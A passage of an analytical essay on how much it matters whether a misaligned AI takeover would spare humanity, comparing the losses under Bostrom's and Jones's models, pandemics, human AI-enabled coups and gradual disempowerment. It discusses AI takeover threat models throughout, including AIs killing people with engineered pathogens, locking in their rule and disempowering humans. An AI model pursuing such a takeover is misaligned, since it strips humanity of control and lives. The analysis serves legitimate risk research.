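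Another commenter thought that travel to other stars would probably never make economic sense. If so, anyone would have far less to lose, but a remnant's share would still be tiny if AIs could use the rest of the solar system. *How to make the future better* estimates that the solar system could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. People who kept only that sunlight would have a substantial share of the future only if neither humans nor AIs could use much of the solar system's remaining energy.

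### Whether survivors could take anything back

Survival would matter to longtermists if it left humanity a chance of retaking control, which extinction would rule out. Suppose 75% of takeovers leave survivors, as Greenblatt estimates, and survivors have a 4% chance of regaining control in time to save the whole human future. The chance of recovery after a takeover is then 3%, which lowers the value of preventing a takeover from 35 to about 34. This change is small, but it is 30 million times as large as the effect of a remnant worth a billionth of H.

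Forethought gives reasons, mostly when discussing human dictators, to think that even 4% may be optimistic. AIs do not grow old, and an AI regime could store copies of its original AI to check that later ones kept the same goals. It could also design new citizens to support it. Regaining Earth would not bring back spacecraft that had already left, and if star systems are easy to defend, people who set out a century later might find most of them permanently taken. Owners could still trade star systems or give them away, but humans would have little to offer that AIs could not make for themselves.

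### What sparing would reveal about an AI's values

If an AI spared people, this might be a sign that it would also do good things elsewhere. How strong a sign depends on how often AIs with bad values would spare people too:

P(good values | spared) = P(spared | good values) × P(good values) ÷ P(spared)

Suppose 20% of AIs that take over have values that would lead to a good future, and all of these spare people. If 75% of takeovers leave survivors, being spared raises the probability of good values from 20% to only 27%. If 22% of takeovers leave survivors, the lowest share that Levin's figures allow, it rises to 91%. So the more likely someone thinks an AI is to spare humanity, the less being spared should reassure them about the long-run future.

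People deciding what to do today have no such observation, so their reason for expecting to be spared matters. If they expect training to give AIs a good deal of human-like concern, they should raise A, because such AIs might treat other minds well too. A hope that aliens would trade for humanity's survival is almost no evidence of what the AIs would do with the galaxies. The same is true of a concern so slight that an AI would devote only a billionth of its resources to it.

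An AI's slight concern for humans may not last, either. A commenter in the discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* pointed out that AIs will build other AIs, and that competition among them could gradually eliminate this concern. Caring about humans is unlikely to help an AI compete. The commenter thought that superintelligences would probably learn to coordinate and stop such competition eventually, but the concern for humans could be gone by then.

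### Futures worse than extinction

An AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions. For someone who adds up value across the whole cosmic endowment, the survivors would be too few for their happiness or misery to change the total much, and the greater danger is that AIs would create suffering on a vast scale elsewhere. *The standard case for delaying AI* doubts that utilitarianism alone supports delay, but accepts that it could if misaligned AI would lead to immense suffering.

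AIs that spare people could produce worse futures than indifferent ones. Soares has argued that aliens who shared some of our values might produce either much better or much worse futures than aliens who shared none, because they would be more likely to create the things we care about, including conscious minds. The same seems true of AIs. An AI with a distorted interest in people might create many beings that can suffer, which an AI that wants only paperclips has little reason to do. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares came to take more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people and reshape them to its own taste. Christiano thought Soares was misjudging how kindness normally works, since people who want to help someone usually try something else when they see their help is unwelcome.

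MacAskill's draft estimate is that suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AIs would fill the cosmic endowment with suffering as intense as the happiness in a good human future. With a weight of ten, this lowers A by 10. If A was otherwise zero, the value of preventing a takeover rises from 35 to 38.5. But people could also cause suffering on this scale. Forethought notes that those who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, and that advanced AI could keep them in power indefinitely. If a human-directed future also carried a 1% chance of this outcome, H would fall by 11, to 89, and the value of preventing a takeover would be slightly below 35.

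## What being spared changes for those who value people alive today

For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the chance of being spared has a large effect on how much there is to lose. With 8.2 billion people and a 10% chance of takeover, expected deaths depend directly on how many people a takeover would kill:

| Average share killed in a takeover | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cutting the chance of takeover from 10% to 9% |
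|---|---|---|
| 95% | 779 million | 78 million |
| 50% | 410 million | 41 million |
| 25% | 205 million | 20.5 million |

Greenblatt's estimate is the middle row, and the top row is a little above Levin's 89%. Expected deaths are almost three quarters lower in the bottom row than in the top one, so if a research budget reduces the chance of takeover equally in every row, each dollar saves almost four times as many lives in the top row. For a longtermist, by contrast, a small surviving remnant changed the value of preventing takeover by about one part in a billion.

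On this view, the last survivors have no special importance. A takeover that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99% of people because 82 million more die, and killing 51% is worse than killing 50% by the same amount. People who want humanity to continue will disagree, and many who care mainly about the living probably also want humanity to continue to some extent.

### How the survivors would live

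A death toll leaves out what happens to everyone else. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence went well, its medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of takeover and that it would kill half of humanity. The table compares this with a world that never builds advanced AI, counting in years as good as an ordinary year today:

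| How survivors live | Change per survivor | Expected change for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years of torment, as bad as ordinary life is good | −80 years | −49 billion years |
| 40 years of confinement, each worth a fifth of an ordinary year | −32 years | −30 billion years |
| 40 ordinary years | 0 | −16 billion years |
| 80 ordinary years | +40 years | 0 |
| 1,400 ordinary years | +1,360 years | +541 billion years |

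If the takeover killed everyone, the expected loss would be 33 billion years. Sparing half of humanity for a life of confinement is therefore only slightly better than extinction, and sparing them for torment is worse. If survivors lived twice as long as they otherwise would have, their extra years would exactly offset the years the dead lost.

A takeover could therefore leave people better off, on average, than having no advanced AI. Someone facing a 50% chance of death would gain years of life on average if survivors lived more than twice as long as that person would otherwise have left. An 85-year-old with six years left would need more than 12 years as a survivor, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would need more than 120.

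That comparison is misleading if people could instead have advanced AI that they control. Everyone might then live 1,400 years, and each person killed in a takeover that wiped out half of humanity would lose 1,400 years of life instead of 40. Even if the AI treated the survivors equally well, the expected loss would be 574 billion years of life. The prospect of very long lives can make a takeover look better than having no AI, but it also makes the loss from each death in a takeover 35 times as large.

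### How alarming a 50% chance of death is

In 2023, Christiano and a commenter argued about survival odds under a post by Soares on cosmopolitan values, which roughly means caring about very different kinds of beings. Christiano thought that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance. He called the two practically the same, because people disagree far more about whether any of this could really happen.

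The commenter thought a 95% chance of death should be almost twice as alarming as a 50% chance, but worried about what readers would imagine happening in the other 50% of cases. An AI that spared people because it cared about them slightly could easily give them long and happy lives. Readers would picture a small utopia, and a 50% chance of that might seem better to them than holding AI back indefinitely and dying of old age.

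Christiano's 70% makes sense if losing control is bad in itself. Counting only deaths, a 50% chance is 56% as bad as a 90% chance. To reach 70%, losing control has to count about 43% as much as certain death:

(0.43 + 0.5) ÷ (0.43 + 0.9) ≈ 0.70

Christiano did not derive the figure this way, and there are other explanations. Another commenter suggested that alarm naturally rises more slowly than risk. Someone whose house might flood this week will take precautions whether the chance is 30% or 80%, and will not work twice as hard if the chance doubles.

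The first commenter also doubted that the surviving half would be a utopia, because an AI that faintly wished to protect weaker beings might also faintly wish to watch its enemies suffer or to exercise arbitrary power over others. On purely selfish grounds, the commenter might prefer to be killed. Christiano agreed that an AI could want things for humans that they would not want for themselves, but he saw little in training that would reward spite. The commenter replied that spite might come from training AIs against one another, or from a clumsy attempt to give them a sense of justice.

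Christiano is right that a factor of two is small compared with the disagreement over whether a takeover will happen. But for someone who has already settled on a probability of takeover, the difference between 50% and 90% is 3.3 billion deaths if it occurs, which is hard to call practically nothing. The commenter's worry also seems justified, since "50% survive" could describe either the second or the last row of the table above.

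### Losing self-government

Even comfortable survivors would have lost the power to govern themselves. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom counts only the length and quality of lives, while ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense to them. Self-government seems to be another such value. People have fought for national independence without expecting it to make them richer or longer-lived, and many would refuse to be owned, even by someone kind.

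Self-government also protects people, because survivors with no power could not enforce any promise of good treatment or object if their treatment got worse. One commenter in the same discussion doubted that powerful people would restrain the cruel ones among them, and hinted at veganism's limited success as evidence. This is a strong reason to fear disempowerment, but anyone who has already lowered their estimate of how good survivors' lives would be because of possible mistreatment shouldn't count it again.

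The main argument against giving self-government much weight of its own is that most people have very little of it now. One person has almost no share in the decisions of 8.2 billion people, and an AI that controlled the large decisions might still leave people free to run their families and towns. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that most people already find technology and institutions mysterious, and that AI could explain the world to them much better. Still, a citizen whose vote has never decided an election could reasonably object to a permanent coup, because they would no longer belong to a group that can reverse its decisions. Permanent disempowerment by an AI would take that away from everyone.

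How much losing self-government matters depends on what the takeover is compared with. Suppose the loss makes every year of life 10% worse. Compared with living 1,400 years in a world that humans control, each survivor loses the equivalent of 140 years, more than three times the 40 or so that the average person has left today. But the survivor's life is still worth 1,260 ordinary years, far more than the 40 they could expect without advanced AI. Self-government is therefore a strong reason to prevent a takeover but a weak reason to do without advanced AI forever, unless no amount of comfort could make up for its loss.

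### What a year of delay is worth

If superintelligence could greatly extend lives, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, and a year of safety research would cut the chance of takeover from 10% to 9%. If a takeover would kill 95% of people, the research would save 78 million lives in expectation, more than would be lost during the delay. If a takeover would kill half, the research would save only 41 million, fewer than would be lost during the delay.

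Bostrom develops this idea into a series of models, which consider only the interests of existing people. The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise prove fatal. In the simplest model, people must launch superintelligence now or never, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

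which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The next model lets people wait while safety improves. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the initial risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which that risk declines. Someone who launches after *t* years can expect to live

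*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

years. The first part counts the years lived while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of living until launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if this is negative. When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, an initial risk of 50% justifies waiting 9.4 years, and a risk of 20% only about eight months. Below about 19%, the model recommends launching at once.

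### Survivors in Bostrom's model

Bostrom mostly treats a catastrophe as killing everyone. In a footnote, he allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity killed, and in the conclusion he suggests that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence is plausibly as high as 100%, because it might not kill everyone. If a takeover were certain but half of humanity survived and lived 1,400 years, life expectancy would be 700 years, well above 40. But this makes the very generous assumption that survivors of a misaligned AI would live as long as people whose AI works as intended.

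The formula can do without it. If *T* is the initial chance of takeover, *s* the share of people who survive one, and *L* the number of good years each survivor can expect, then

*p*₀ = *T* × (1 − *s* × *L* ÷ 1,400)

With Shlegeris's 35% for the chance of takeover, and safety still improving by 10% a year, the best delays are:

| What follows a takeover | *p*₀ | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 35% | 6.0 years |
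| 89% die (Levin), and the rest live 1,400 good years | 31% | 4.9 years |
| Half die, and the rest live 1,400 good years | 17.5% | None |
| Half die, and the rest live 1,400 years half as good | 26% | 3.3 years |
| Half die, and the rest live 40 ordinary years | 34.5% | 5.8 years |
| Half die, and the rest suffer for 1,400 years | 52.5% | 9.8 years |

Being spared greatly shortens the recommended delay only if survivors get the long lives that a successful launch would bring. If they live ordinary lives, the delay falls by less than two months. In this model, a successful launch is worth 35 times as much as an ordinary life, so an ordinary life after a takeover counts as almost a total loss. In the last row, the suffering is as intense as the happiness that success would bring, so people should wait longer than if the takeover killed everyone.

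The table probably understates the case for waiting. A constant death rate of one in 40 would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people die when they are old. With the actual death rate, some delay is worthwhile whenever *p*₀ is above about 6%, instead of 19%. That includes the third row of the table, where the model's best option is to launch at once.

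In Bostrom's later versions, if people discount future years by 3% and safety never improves, the advice is never to launch when the risk of death is 50%, but to launch at once when it is 20%. Someone who thought a takeover 50% likely would therefore switch from "never" to "now" on learning that it would kill 40% of people and give the rest long, good lives, because the risk of death would fall to 20%. Other versions give less value to each additional year of life, or assume that safety research speeds up once developers have the real system to study. The advice is then often to pause for months or a few years at that late stage, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not endorse any particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could push AI work into secret or military projects.

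### Jones on growth and extinction

In the simpler of two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. How long people should keep using it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If they value each doubling of consumption equally, they should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a total risk of about one in three to become 55 times richer. If the value of consumption levels off toward a ceiling, which many economists find more realistic, they should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use it at all in either case.

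Jones's second model has a single risk at the start. Society should accept AI if the chance of extinction is below

δ\* = 1 − *U*₀ ÷ *U*₁

where *U*₀ is total well-being without AI and *U*₁ is total well-being if AI succeeds. When the value of consumption has a ceiling, raising growth from 2% to 10% justifies a risk of only 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would justify only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth jumps to 29%. Additional years of life don't lose their value as additional consumption does, so they can compensate for a risk of death much better.

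Nobody survives a failure in Jones's models. To include survivors, suppose that a share *s* of people live through a takeover and then live as well as they would have without AI. The highest acceptable chance of takeover becomes

*T* = δ\* ÷ [1 − *s* × (1 − δ\*)]

| Share killed in a takeover | Acceptable chance of takeover if AI only raises growth | Acceptable chance if AI also halves the death rate |
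|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 45% |
| 25% | 17% | 62% |

In Jones's model, when AI only raises growth, a 10% chance of takeover is too high if takeover would kill half of humanity but acceptable if it would kill a quarter. Surviving to live an ordinary life matters far more in this model than in Bostrom's, because life with successful AI is only modestly better than life without AI, worth about 1.4 times as much even when AI halves the death rate.

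Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma'*, and a correction published in August 2025 found that pausing can be the best choice. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

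### Objections to gambling with everyone's lives

One objection is that adding up life-years ignores who gets them. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. The commenter expected almost everyone to find the certain killing repugnant, but thought anyone who cared at all about future generations would find the gamble even worse, since it would probably leave none. Bostrom answered that the model shows only that life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. There may also be a moral difference between killing people and letting a technology advance, and some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same odds.

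Jones also acknowledges that the models treat a 10% chance of extinction the same as the death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way, though many people feel that extinction is worse. For those people, being spared matters more than it would if only the number of deaths counted.

The results also depend on people caring almost entirely about the living. The commenter who compared the two 97% bargains also recalculated Bostrom's timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the purely self-interested choice is to launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth would still leave 1,008 years and would allow a delay of 11 years, which would reduce the risk to about 6%. A defender of the focus on the living replied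 to similar criticism by citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked plainly did not find extinction uniquely bad. Neither shows that people would refuse to give up a tenth of their life expectancy.

Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause once AI is ready grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates have already fallen to the level superintelligence was supposed to achieve. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it grows to almost 15 years. A commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although it would remove much of the reason to hurry.

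In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people would be baffled if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000. Building superintelligence anyway, on the theory that they misunderstand their own interests, would be paternalism. Haggstrom thinks developers should first obtain informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's answer to Kulveit applies here too. A surgical patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and a similar analysis could inform a choice about AI, whoever makes it. People considering that choice would need to know how likely they were to survive a takeover and what kind of life they could expect afterward.

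## Ranking AI takeover against other catastrophes

People who want to prevent an AI takeover have limited money and time, which they could also spend on preventing other catastrophes. In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt claims that the expected death toll should rarely affect this choice. He thinks that, on typical worldviews, a person should act in much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people, and whether they think it is 10% or 90% likely to cause extinction. Humans would lose power either way, and the future would probably be much less good.

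A ranking changes only when one option gains or loses enough value to pass another. The table shows how much worse a takeover becomes, on several views, when its chance of causing extinction rises from 10% to 90%. It uses Greenblatt's estimate that takeovers with survivors kill 35% of people on average and sets the value of a good human future at 100.

| What a person counts | Loss if extinction is 10% likely | Loss if extinction is 90% likely | Increase |
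|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run value, if the AIs' civilization is always worthless | 100 | 100 | Almost none |
| Long-run value, if only AIs that spare people build something good, worth 30 | 73 | 97 | 1.3 times |
| Deaths among people alive today | 41.5% of humanity | 93.5% of humanity | 2.3 times |
| Only whether the human species survives | 10% chance of losing it | 90% chance of losing it | 9 times |

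Greenblatt's claim holds up well for longtermists, who would change their ranking only if another cause were already very close to AI takeover. It is weaker for people who count present lives, and it fails for anyone who cares mainly about the survival of the human species. But people disagree much more about the size of the risk from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group's median probability of extinction or collapse caused by AI was more than 160 times the skeptics'. Most people's priorities will depend far more on whether they expect a takeover at all, and on how much they think a dollar can do about it, than on whether a misaligned AI would spare humanity.

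### A funder with two close options

A twofold or threefold difference in the expected death toll of a takeover can still decide between similar projects. Suppose a funder who counts only present lives can afford one of two grants. One would lower the chance of a takeover by 0.01 percentage points, and the other would lower the chance of a pandemic that kills 30% of humanity by 0.02 points. The pandemic grant would save 492,000 lives in expectation. The takeover grant would save 205,000 if a takeover would kill a quarter of humanity, 410,000 with Greenblatt's estimate of half, and 730,000 with Levin's 89%. The grants are equal if a takeover would kill 60%, so the pandemic grant saves more on Greenblatt's estimate and the takeover grant saves more on Levin's, although both think their disagreement should rarely matter.

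The pandemic grant would be the better choice under all three estimates if it were four times as effective, and the worse one under all three if it were a quarter as effective. The death toll therefore matters most to a funder choosing between projects of similar value.

Whether funders prioritize present lives or the long-term future can also affect which AI work they support. Greenblatt notes that some measures might prevent deaths from failed takeover attempts without stopping a takeover in the long run. A longtermist would see little value in such measures. For someone who counts present lives, Greenblatt's figures imply that preventing a failed attempt that would have killed 10% of humanity does a fifth as much good as preventing an average takeover.

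### Engineered pandemics

Survivors of a pandemic would still control their own future. If a pandemic killed 99% of humanity, about 82 million people would remain, with modern knowledge of farming and whatever tools and supplies the dead left. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes humanity as reasonably resilient even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people. The survivors might rebuild, and their descendants might settle other galaxies. An AI takeover that killed nobody would leave a hundred times as many people alive, but they could not expect their descendants to have that chance.

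The next table again values a good human future at 100. The probabilities in it are only illustrations.

| Event | People killed | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, after which the AIs build nothing of value | None | 100 |
| Takeover, after which the AIs build a civilization worth 60 | None | 40 |
| Pandemic kills 99% of people, with a 95% chance of full recovery | 8.1 billion | 5 |
| Pandemic kills everyone, and nobody else ever settles the galaxies | 8.2 billion | 100 |
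| Pandemic kills everyone, with a 70% chance that other intelligent life settles the galaxies and creates 80% as much value | 8.2 billion | 44 |

In the long run, a bloodless takeover by AIs that build nothing of value is 20 times as bad as the pandemic that kills 99% of people. Someone who counts only present lives would consider the pandemic vastly worse, unless the AIs treated people terribly.

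The last row allows for a successor species. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill called one probable if a pandemic wiped out humanity. AIs that had taken over would probably prevent one from evolving. With the numbers in the table, a takeover is worse than extinction by pandemic only if the AIs' civilization is worth less than 56. Whether the AIs spare people affects this comparison only as evidence of what else they value.

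A successor species might never evolve. Intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, which may have only about half a billion habitable years left. But evolution wouldn't have to start from nothing. A virus that killed only humans, for example, would leave chimpanzees alive. Even if a new species did evolve, it would eventually face its own risk of an AI takeover. If that risk were 35%, and such a takeover left nothing of value, the loss in the last row would rise from 44 to about 64.

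MacAskill estimates a less than 1% chance that something by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that something will meaningfully affect the long-term value of its civilization. At 1% and 50%, events of the second kind need to change the value of the future by an average of only two points out of 100 to matter as much. MacAskill concedes that people can't predict the effects of many such events, which lowers the 50%, but he thinks not by enough to change the conclusion. A commenter asked whether the 1% allows for mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Some scientists fear these could get past the immune defenses of many species, so they might also wipe out humanity's potential successors.

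Hutchinson's more general doubt is that almost everything people do to influence the distant future fades within centuries, whereas preventing extinction seems to have a permanent effect. One commenter replied that the effect is permanent only if humanity later becomes very hard to kill, perhaps by spreading through space, and that the same spread could make values and institutions just as hard to remove. This seems right about an AI takeover, because if AIs that never age controlled most of the reachable galaxies, their rule could last as long as the effects of extinction.

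Work on pandemics could also reduce deaths in a takeover. In both *AI 2027* and Clymer's story, the AI kills most of its victims with engineered pathogens. If a takeover is 35% likely, defenses that lowered its average death toll from 50% to 49.9% of humanity would save almost 2.9 million lives in expectation. Even this small effect may not hold, because an AI capable of taking over might find a way around those defenses.

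### People who seize power with AI

People who seize power usually want others alive to work for them, admire them or fear them. An AI might not, so the risk of extinction has been one of the main reasons to consider an AI takeover worse than a human one. If the AI would spare people, the two outcomes are much more alike. In both, billions of people live under a ruler they can't remove, and which is worse depends mostly on what the ruler wants.

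Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how one person or a small group could come to rule a country, and perhaps the world. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI systems loyal only to the leader could replace all of them. The head of an AI company could also build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts, or keep the most capable AI for a few insiders.

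Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first published in January 2025, that AIs might well rule better than humans. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward AIs only for good behavior and can watch them much more closely. Davidson considered the AIs of the time kinder and more honest than most people.

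But an AI or a person that seizes power is unlikely to be typical. An AI takeover would show that training had failed, which is a reason to expect worse values. Davidson thinks it would mainly show a failure to make the AI accept human authority, and that the AI might still have absorbed many of the values its developers wanted. Among humans, narcissists and psychopaths would be more likely to take over, and humans are more likely than AIs to be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity more than kindness, and the resulting AIs might waste much of the future.

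Readers on the online forum LessWrong debated the essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* in its comments. One objected that AIs trained by trial and error often learn goals their developers never intended, and that an AI takeover was much more likely to end in extinction. Another answered that no human has ever had absolute power over the world. Past conquerors needed followers, but a Hitler who could replace people with AIs might kill more than 95% of people. The first reader replied that people under a dictator would still have some chance of a better world later, while extinction would end that chance. This is a good reason to prefer a human dictator to an AI that kills everyone, but a much weaker reason to prefer one to an AI that spares people. Their disagreement therefore depends heavily on how likely an AI that took over would be to spare people.

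For a longtermist, suppose a world under a human dictator would be worth 40, compared with 100 for a future that humanity directs freely:

| Value of the AIs' civilization | Loss from an AI takeover | Loss from a human takeover | Effect of turning an AI takeover into a human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| 30 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | −20 |

The ranking reverses when the AIs' civilization is worth 40. The last column matters because some work on AI safety might replace an AI takeover with a human one. Research that only made AIs obey their owners would make an AI takeover less likely, but it would also give would-be dictators more reliable helpers. A longtermist who agreed with Davidson should prefer research that also makes AIs refuse to help with a coup. Another LessWrong commenter suggested comparing worlds where alignment only just fails with worlds where it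 only just succeeds, because extra work can change those cases. AIs whose alignment only just fails are more likely to have kept some human values, which makes the lower rows of the table more relevant.

Funding levels could matter more than any of this. MacAskill guesses that people in effective altruism and AI safety devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labor, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to preventing AI-enabled human takeover. If the two risks are equally likely and equally tractable, and the effect of an extra dollar falls in proportion to what others have already spent, then a dollar spent on preventing human takeover reduces risk 10 to 100 times as much as one spent on AI safety. If an AI takeover would kill 90% of people and a human one 10%, the AI takeover would be only nine times as deadly, so preventing human takeover would still take priority. This model is too simple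 to settle the matter, but it suggests that the death toll is rarely the deciding factor.

A critic of work on coups pointed out that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build AI. If a human takeover destroyed only a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of it, anyone who thought an AI takeover more than 10% likely might welcome a coup. But the coup's leaders would have to trust AIs with enough power to seize a country, and Forethought warns that misaligned AIs could help stage a coup and later take power themselves. A coup would therefore bring lasting safety from AI takeover mainly if alignment had already gone fairly well, in which case an AI takeover was less likely to begin with.

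Much of the practical work helps against both kinds of takeover, so someone funding it doesn't need to decide which is worse. Forethought recommends auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, protecting them from tampering, even by senior executives, and sharing information about what they can do. Hutchinson adds that pausing AI development or protecting whistleblowers would help with both.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

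*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control over governments and companies. Governments and companies also serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

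David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if AIs did what particular people wanted. Civilization as a whole might still head toward something nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake. In Robert Wiblin's introduction to the interview, Duvenaud compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly had no part in the huge new source of wealth that appeared.

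For a longtermist, a gradual loss of influence is as bad as a bloodless takeover if the same AIs end up controlling the galaxies. The timing of that loss matters more to someone concerned with people alive today. If people lived well for 60 years before their position became dangerous, most of today's adults would have died of other causes by then, unless AI had greatly extended their lives. A takeover that killed half of humanity within a decade would be far more urgent. If the AIs that took over spared everyone and treated them well, most of that difference in urgency would disappear.

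If we expect a misaligned AI to spare humanity, gradual disempowerment therefore becomes closer to takeover in importance, but the two still require different work. Research that stops AIs from scheming would do little for people whose governments no longer need them. If alignment research goes well, more of the remaining danger will come from institutions.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption affects how likely the scenario is, because mass unemployment or political conflict could slow AI development and give people time and a reason to take back control. Either could also give an ambitious leader an excuse to seize power, and the gradual scenario would then end in a human takeover.

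### What the Summit's attendees would fund

The February 2026 survey of leaders in the field, whose median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%, also asked how the existential risk community should shift its resources. Respondents rated each area from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Work on better futures, which aims to improve the long-run future beyond survival, averaged +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

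The slight preference for less work on misaligned takeover came almost entirely from respondents who expect advanced AI later. Survey respondents estimated the year by which there would be an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than humans. Those who answered 2032 or earlier leaned toward more work on misaligned takeover, while those who gave a later year leaned substantially toward less.

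Kulveit, who commented on the results, was not surprised by the negative score because the question was confusing. Some people probably asked for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where giving more to one area meant taking it from another. Someone who assumed a fixed budget could give misaligned takeover a negative score and still think it deserved more money than anything else.

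A smaller poll supports this reading. MacAskill asked attendees at the same event to rank nine areas for a highly capable person who could work on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not representative. But ranking second out of nine still makes misaligned AI a high priority for this group, even if some members would move money elsewhere.

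The categories also overlap. A March 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether to reduce the risk of "our" extinction or improve the futures in which "we" survive. The organizers defined "we" as all Earth-originating intelligent life, so an AI takeover that killed every human would not necessarily count as extinction. In the *Discussion Thread*, Peter Wildeford wrote that the choice was less clear-cut than people thought, because much catastrophic risk doesn't come from literal extinction. A funder with separate budgets for survival and better futures could pay for the same alignment project from either one, depending on how it defined "we".

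The Summit survey does not show that anyone moved away from misaligned takeover because they expected humanity to be spared. It had no question about how likely a takeover was to kill everyone, and respondents who explained their choices gave other reasons. One favored the most neglected areas. Another thought politicians and the public might find human takeover easier to understand. Hutchinson had noticed longtermists shifting from extinction toward concentration of power. She suggested this was because alignment looked more promising than before, AI was advancing at a pace that gave ambitious people time to plan but governments little time to respond, and American government was in a worse state than expected. She also worried that she had changed her own priorities partly out of deference to the general mood.

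MacAskill does connect the shift to survival. He thinks it more than 50% likely, and perhaps 80% or more, that the human species would continue past 2100 if AIs disempowered it, and he concludes that AI safety is about who guides the future. His conclusion changes why a longtermist would work on AI safety more than how much they should do. He also gave the funding gap as a reason for the shift. A future survey could test whether expecting to be spared affects priorities by asking each person for their probability of extinction given takeover and checking whether it predicts where they would put the next dollar.

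## Whether it is accurate to say that everyone would die

If MacAskill is right that the human species would probably survive being disempowered, the best-known sentence in this debate, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is false. It combines two predictions, that building superintelligence soon with methods like today's would lead to an AI takeover, and that the takeover would kill every human being. The title leaves out "soon", but MIRI, its authors' institute, has written that never building superintelligence would be tragic and that humanity should build it once it knows how to do so safely.

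Critics of the sentence often dispute different halves of it. Greenblatt and Christiano take the risk of takeover seriously but doubt that it would kill everyone. If they are right, the danger is real but the book's title misdescribes it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, mainly dispute the takeover itself, and if they are right, the main danger in the book is imaginary.

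### The 2024 dispute over MIRI's message

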